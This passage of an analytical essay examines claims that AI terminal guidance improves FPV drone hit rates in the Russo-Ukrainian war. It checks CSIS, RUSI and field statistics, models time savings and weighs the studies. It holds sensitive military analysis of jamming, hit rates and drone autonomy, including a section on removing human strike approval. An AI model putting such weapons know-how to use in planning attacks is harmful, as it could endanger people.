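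CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. In the same paper, front-line operators put the usual rate for small, cheap FPV drones at 10–15 per cent, rising to 30–50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. All these figures are estimates from interviews. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on the improvement, but some of those companies sell guidance systems, and CSIS gives no count of sorties with and without those systems.

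CSIS describes the gain as three- to fourfold, which fits only the top of its 10–20 per cent starting range. Going from 20 to 75 per cent is a 3.75-fold improvement, but starting from 10 per cent makes it 7.5-fold. For skilled pilots, reaching 75 per cent would be only a 1.5- to 2.5-fold improvement. RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* found that 60–80 per cent of FPV drones miss. Going from the remaining 20–40 per cent to 75 per cent is a gain of about two- to fourfold.

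Jajcay kept his own statistics, and they are the most detailed of the three:

| Outcome of a sortie | Share |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Brought down by enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target but did not explode | about 10% |
| Lost to interference from other drones | at least 3% |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming without warning | about 3% |
| Everything else, including pilot error and dead batteries (by subtraction) | about 10% |

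These figures allow a rough check on CSIS's 70–80 per cent. If guidance had saved every drone the team lost to jamming or interference, about 90 in 100 would have reached the target instead of 53. With the same proportion of duds, about 73 would have exploded there. CSIS's figure is therefore possible even for a competent team, but only if guidance works almost perfectly. In practice, guidance could not have saved a drone that lost its link before the target came into view.

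Even perfect guidance would have left many requests unanswered. Jajcay's success rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if it includes the missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming. The team must therefore have turned down between 30 and 53 per cent of requests.

These rates describe fighting in 2024 and early 2025, and sources disagree about what has happened since. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that Jajcay was right at the time but that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. He dates its large-scale use on short-range FPV drones to 2025. A month later, Molloy called AI terminal guidance "immature and unreliable at scale". Her remark comes in a chapter on defending against drones, so it may mainly reflect the threat from Russian ones. Elsewhere she writes that both armies have been adding terminal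 guidance to their FPV drones. The technology can be widely used and still unevenly reliable, and "largely solved" looks too strong without a hit rate to support it.

Official totals offer only a crude check on the FPV hit rate. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) reported the defence minister's count of 819,737 successful, video-confirmed strikes by FPV and bomber drones in 2025. Molloy puts Ukraine's drone consumption that year at more than 200,000 a month, or at least 2.4 million. Dividing strikes by drones consumed gives a hit rate of about a third. This estimate is very rough because bomber drones can strike and return, and the consumption figure may include drones that never attacked anything. It is closer to the rates of RUSI and Jajcay than to 75 per cent.

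### What a higher hit rate does to the time

If each sortie has the same chance *p* of hitting, a crew needs an average of 1/*p* sorties for one hit. That is 6.7 sorties at a 15 per cent chance and 1.3 at 75 per cent. This fits CSIS's report that guidance can reduce the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two.

Suppose each sortie takes three minutes, the shortest flight that Ukraine's deputy defence minister gave for an FPV drone, and the crew flies them one after another. The average time to a hit then falls from 20 minutes to four. The saving shrinks quickly when the crew was better to begin with:

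| Hit rate without guidance | Average sorties per hit | Average time | Saved by guidance at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (CSIS, typical) | 6.7 | 20 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 30% (RUSI, midpoint) | 3.3 | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 43% (Jajcay's team) | 2.3 | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 50% (CSIS, best pilots) | 2.0 | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |

Terminal guidance saves time only by avoiding repeat attempts. It does not speed up the drone's flight, the search for a target or the approval of a strike.

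A crew may also need more sorties than the average suggests. To have at least a 90 per cent chance of a hit, a crew with a 15 per cent hit rate must be ready to fly 15 sorties, which would take 45 minutes. With a 75 per cent hit rate, two are enough. A truck driving at 30 km/h covers 10 km in 20 minutes, so a crew that doesn't hit a moving target early may not hit it at all.

Three minutes per attempt is optimistic. If every attempt took the 15 minutes that Jajcay's team needed from request to strike, the averages would be 100 and 20 minutes. A second attempt should be quicker because the crew already knows where the target is, so the true average per attempt is probably between three and 15 minutes. Crews can also send several drones at once if they have enough pilots and free radio channels, which saves time but uses more drones.

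The calculation treats each sortie as independent, but a jammer that brings down the first drone will probably bring down the second. Jajcay complained that commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on. In those conditions, a crew without terminal guidance could fly all day without a hit, and guidance would save far more than 16 minutes.

### One tank in hours, three in two minutes

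A hit may not stop an armoured vehicle. RUSI describes one case where crews spent hours immobilising a single tank with FPV drones. By comparison, five guided artillery shells knocked out three tanks in two minutes.

A drone attack can take hours to disable a tank. Suppose only one hit in three disables it. At a 15 per cent hit rate, the crew would need 20 sorties on average, which would take one hour at three minutes per sortie or five hours at 15 minutes. Guidance that raised the hit rate to 75 per cent would cut the average to four sorties, or between 12 minutes and an hour. The guided shells would still be several times faster.

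RUSI's comparison covers only a few tanks, and its two-minute figure may exclude the time taken to find them and aim a gun at them. Artillery's greater speed also helps only when an army has shells, and Molloy notes that FPV drones became central to Ukraine's defence partly because Ukraine was short of artillery ammunition.

Where a mortar is available, though, it can still hit ordinary targets sooner than a guided drone. Jajcay writes that skilled mortar crews can reliably hit a target within five minutes, even under jamming, and that he could not remember his team striking anything beyond mortar range. His team would have needed 15 minutes even with a guided drone that hit on the first attempt.

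## How much of the gain analysts credit to AI

Most analysts agree that drones have changed how both armies fight, but they give AI much less of the credit. Some of the larger claims for AI also include gains that came from the drones and the network.

### What the main studies found

The most detailed study of AI itself is Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 paper for CSIS, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Bondar found AI useful for individual tasks, such as recognising vehicles, steering drones on their final approach and sorting intercepted messages. She found no full autonomy, and people still decided whether to engage. In December 2024, for example, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using ground robots and FPV drones without infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely.

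*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), published three months later by the Institute for the Study of War, reached a harsher verdict based on combat footage, official statements and press reports. It found that neither army was using AI drones at scale as of early June 2025. Both had struggled with machine vision and focused on fibre-optic drones instead. Footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet lock onto an armoured vehicle, veer off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" and said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away, whereas CSIS had put the average recognition range in combat at 1 km. The manufacturer's account deserves some weight, since companies have little reason to play down a technology they are developing.

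Analysts disagree partly over what counts as AI. The Institute for the Study of War treats locking onto a target as machine learning and reserves "AI" for drones that select targets and adapt by themselves. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), notes that the simplest guidance systems only follow contrast in the image and need no training data. Ukrainians often call these systems AI too.

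Kostiuk and colleagues interviewed soldiers, developers and officials in Ukraine and NATO countries. They call AI a "process accelerator" that has cut the decision loop "from days to minutes", the largest claim for its speed in any of these studies. But they credit satellite links with targeting cycles of under five minutes, and software such as Kropyva and Delta with shortening the time from sensor to shooter. These explanations overlap, so the gain cannot all be attributed to AI. They support the days-to-minutes claim with a footnote to an RBC-Ukraine article about Delta, but the article's headline claim, that Ukrainian AI spots enemy equipment in two seconds, is about the speed of detection rather than of decisions.

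In February 2024, Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington called drones an evolution in warfare, not a revolution, because people piloted most of them and the networks connecting them were poor. Her point about pilots holds up better than her point about networks, now that Delta is in use across Ukraine's forces.

Kaushal and Cranny-Evans found in August 2026 that Russian targeting had improved greatly but had not produced decisive breakthroughs. They interviewed four specialists and two serving Ukrainians, and used strike databases and Russian military writing. They treat drones as one part of a system that also includes more accurate artillery and air-launched weapons. One of their examples is the Rubicon Centre, a Russian unit that hunts Ukrainian drone crews, radars and jammers. It reportedly destroyed 70 per cent of the drone units in one Ukrainian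 brigade, and it finds crews partly by detecting their antennas. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans expect such methods to outlast the drones Rubicon now uses. Russia still lacks the skilled, mobile troops to exploit the gaps its strikes open.

### A revolution without much AI

The case that warfare has undergone a revolution is stronger than the case that AI drove it. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026), Zagorodnyuk sets a demanding test for a military revolution. New technology must make established ways of fighting unreliable and force armies to reorganise. Railways and the telegraph fail his test because they transformed logistics and command but left the basic logic of battle largely unchanged.

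Zagorodnyuk, who was Ukraine's defence minister in 2019–20, argues that cheap, precise weapons in large numbers pass it. Troops who gather for an attack usually take losses before they meet enemy ground forces, so Russia has largely replaced big formations with groups of a few soldiers. Controlling the sky with fighter jets no longer protects troops from drones flying tens of metres above the ground. He concedes that shortages pushed Ukraine towards drones. But he answers the objection that they are a poor country's substitute for an air force by pointing out that Iranian drones have also strained the defences of the United States and its Gulf partners, which have advanced air forces.

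Zagorodnyuk calls fully autonomous weapons immature and writes that much of the intelligence in drone warfare "is still human". He attributes sensor-to-shooter times of minutes, sometimes seconds, to the shared picture that Delta provides. His argument would hold even if AI played only a small part. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, also argues for a revolution, and he has a commercial interest in drones.

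Another argument comes from an exercise in Estonia in which Ukrainian drone units beat NATO formations in simulated combat. Zagorodnyuk writes that regional exercises and war games in 2025 revealed "a shocking lack of preparedness" for this kind of fighting. An exercise can show whether troops hide their vehicles, spread out and react to a drone overhead. It is much weaker evidence of how many vehicles they would lose in combat, because the simulated losses depend on the rules for scoring a hit. A simulation also leaves out the jamming and duds that spoiled many of Jajcay's sorties, unless its organisers build them in. Ukrainian crews also have years of combat experience, so even a victory in a realistic exercise would not show what AI had added.

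### Drones' share of the damage

Estimates of the share of damage caused by drones have risen to more than 95 per cent, but they do not all measure the same thing. RUSI's estimate comes from Watling and Reynolds, who visited five brigades and several assault units in November 2024 and January 2025. They present their report as field notes and say it is "not an academic study". The Australian Army Research Centre gives the same range as RUSI for equipment, adds a figure for casualties and calls the evidence "unambiguous". The highest figure comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026).

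| Source | What it measures | Drones' share |
|---|---|---|
| RUSI, February 2025 | Russian equipment damaged or destroyed | 60–70% |
| Australian Army Research Centre, 2026 | Battlefield casualties | About 80% |
| Zagorodnyuk, April 2026 | Enemy casualties caused by drone units | Over 80% |
| Thomas, quoting Fedorov, September 2026 | Battlefield strikes | Over 95% |

A count of strikes favours drones because each drone usually attacks a single target, and a strike need not destroy anything. Drones can also have a high share because other weapons are in short supply. If drones destroy 60 vehicles in a month and artillery destroys 40, the drones' share is 60 per cent. If a shell shortage then cuts the artillery's total to 20, the drones' share rises to 75 per cent even though they have destroyed no more vehicles. Ukraine's daily artillery fire did fall by a third to a half between mid-2022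 and 2026, and Watling and Reynolds tie the drones' large share partly to this shortage.

They also found that drones and artillery work best together. The head of a Ukrainian manufacturers' association described one combination to CSIS, in which small drones wear down the defences around an important target and artillery then strikes it. A tally that credits each destroyed vehicle to one weapon doesn't show this cooperation.

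Zagorodnyuk adds that drone units make up 20 per cent of Ukraine's personnel. If they cause 80 per cent of the casualties, they cause 16 times as many per person as the rest of the force. That is impressive even allowing for the infantry who hold the line and the gunners who force the enemy to disperse. But the figure covers all drones, and people fly most of them by hand.

The drones' share could also fall. Justin Bronk of RUSI told Forces News that relying too heavily on drones would help Russia, because it has the world's best defences against them. Russian attacks on the places where drone crews hide had already killed more operators.

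### How many drones had AI guidance

CSIS reported that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it obtained that year. This share is uncertain because CSIS describes the 2 million as "built" in one passage and "contracted" in another, and because Ukraine may not have received all 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year.

Even on generous assumptions, AI guidance can have produced only a small share of the hits in 2024. If Ukraine flew all 10,000 AI-guided drones as attack drones that year and 75 per cent hit, they scored 7,500 hits. CSIS counts more than 1.5 million FPV drones produced in 2024. If the other 1.49 million all flew and hit 15–30 per cent of the time, they scored between 223,500 and 447,000 hits. The guided drones would account for about 2 to 3 per cent of the total. Some units may have added guidance to ordinary drones,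 but they would have had to convert many more than 10,000 to raise that share much.

Later figures are much harder to find. The Institute for the Study of War gives no count for 2025, and neither do Kostiuk and colleagues in their chapter on AI. Axe dates large-scale use to that year but gives no total. Zagorodnyuk cites a reported 4 million Ukrainian drones in 2025, most of them small FPV models. If all of them were attack drones with the hit rates above, Ukraine would have needed between about 670,000 and 1.1 million AI-guided ones for half the hits to involve AI. That many could have been affordable, since one Ukrainian company told CSIS that its guidance module cost around $50 to $100. But nobody has published figures showing that production reached that level.

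There is better evidence that fibre-optic cables, which counter jamming without AI, spread widely. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that fibre-optic models made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20 per cent. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, but its heavy use of these drones makes it doubtful that AI had become the standard answer to jamming by then.

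### What the evidence can support

Many of the people who know most about these systems benefit from the systems' good reputation. Manufacturers supplied part of the evidence for CSIS's 70–80 per cent success rate. Kostiuk and colleagues cite a guidance system's maker for the claim that the system is reliable in the final approach. Ukraine's government also has something to offer foreign partners. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that up to 12 British defence companies could train AI on Ukrainian battlefield data inside a protected system. These interests don't make the claims false, but they make independent tests more important.

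The studies also rely on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The Institute for the Study of War cites CSIS among its sources for the finding that neither side used AI drones at scale, and Kostiuk and colleagues rely on CSIS to describe what Ukrainians mean by autonomy. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans take their hit rate for FPV drones from Jajcay's single team.

Comparing 2022 with 2025 does not isolate the effect of AI either, because so much else changed. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, the number of Starlink terminals in Ukraine grew from about 5,000 in early 2022 to as many as 200,000 in October 2025. Over the same period, Ukraine adopted Delta across its forces, produced drones by the million and gained years of combat experience. Russian gunners were already completing targeting cycles in a few minutes in 2022 with ordinary drones.

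In a rare attempt to test a weapon's effect statistically, Kaushal and Cranny-Evans compared weekly Lancet strikes with weekly Russian shelling on three parts of the front over about 130 weeks. More Lancet strikes were associated with less shelling, with correlations of −0.28 to −0.31 on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Squaring those values suggests the two measures share only about 8 to 10 per cent of their variation.

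The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but Russia might have used Lancets where it was short of shells. To see which came first, Kaushal and Cranny-Evans compared shelling with Lancet use one, two and three weeks earlier. The largest estimate, at three weeks, was −0.28, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.64 to 0.08, which includes zero, so the data are consistent with no effect. Even a clearer result would have measured the effect of the whole weapon rather than that of its automated guidance alone.

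A direct test of terminal guidance would be much simpler. A unit could fly similar missions, choosing at random whether to switch the guidance on for each one, and count the hits. If guidance raises the hit rate from 30 to 75 per cent, about 20 sorties of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A team that already hits 43 per cent of the time would need just under 40 of each. The real number would be higher because one jammer can defeat several drones in a row, but still tiny compared with the millions of drones Ukraine uses. Ukrainian units may well have run such tests and kept the results secret.

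### Whether human approval is now the slowest step

Human approval can take seconds if a local commander has authorised the crew in advance, or days if the information needs central review. Delegating the decision can therefore save far more time than image-recognition software can.

With terminal guidance, the pilot approves the target before the software takes over. From 1 km away, a drone flying at 60 km/h takes a minute to arrive. If jamming cuts the link just after the lock, the drone strikes on approval that is a minute old, and nobody can call off the attack even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target in that time.

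Removing the pilot's decision would save little time on a single strike. If confirming the target takes ten seconds and the flight takes three minutes, the saving is about 5 per cent. The argument for autonomy is stronger when one person controls several drones. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukrainian units using software from the company Swarmer typically fly three to eight at once. If eight drones found targets at the same moment and each check took ten seconds, the last would wait 70 seconds. By then a moving truck could be hundreds of metres away, so the drone would have to keep following it.

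Russia may already be testing drones that avoid that wait. The Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone that flew in groups of two to six in May 2025 and reportedly selected targets without an operator authorising the final strike. Russian forces reportedly launched 30 to 50 a day. The account does not show how often the drones chose correctly or whether they struck faster than piloted drones.

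According to CSIS, Ukraine's long-term aim is to automate as much as possible and leave people only the decision to engage. Human approval would then take up a larger share of a shorter process. For example, if approval takes one minute out of five and software halves the other four, approval becomes one minute out of three. That would increase the pressure to delegate the decision to software, but there are good reasons not to. CSIS warns that the models can behave unpredictably in combat, and Kostiuk and colleagues argue that a person must remain accountable because no legal framework makes a machine responsible.

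AI could also help people decide faster without replacing them. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia's front-line drone attacks from past data* that one such tool, which ranks artillery plans, was in trials in October. A commander given a short list of good options might choose sooner, but the tool would save no time if staff had to recheck every plan.
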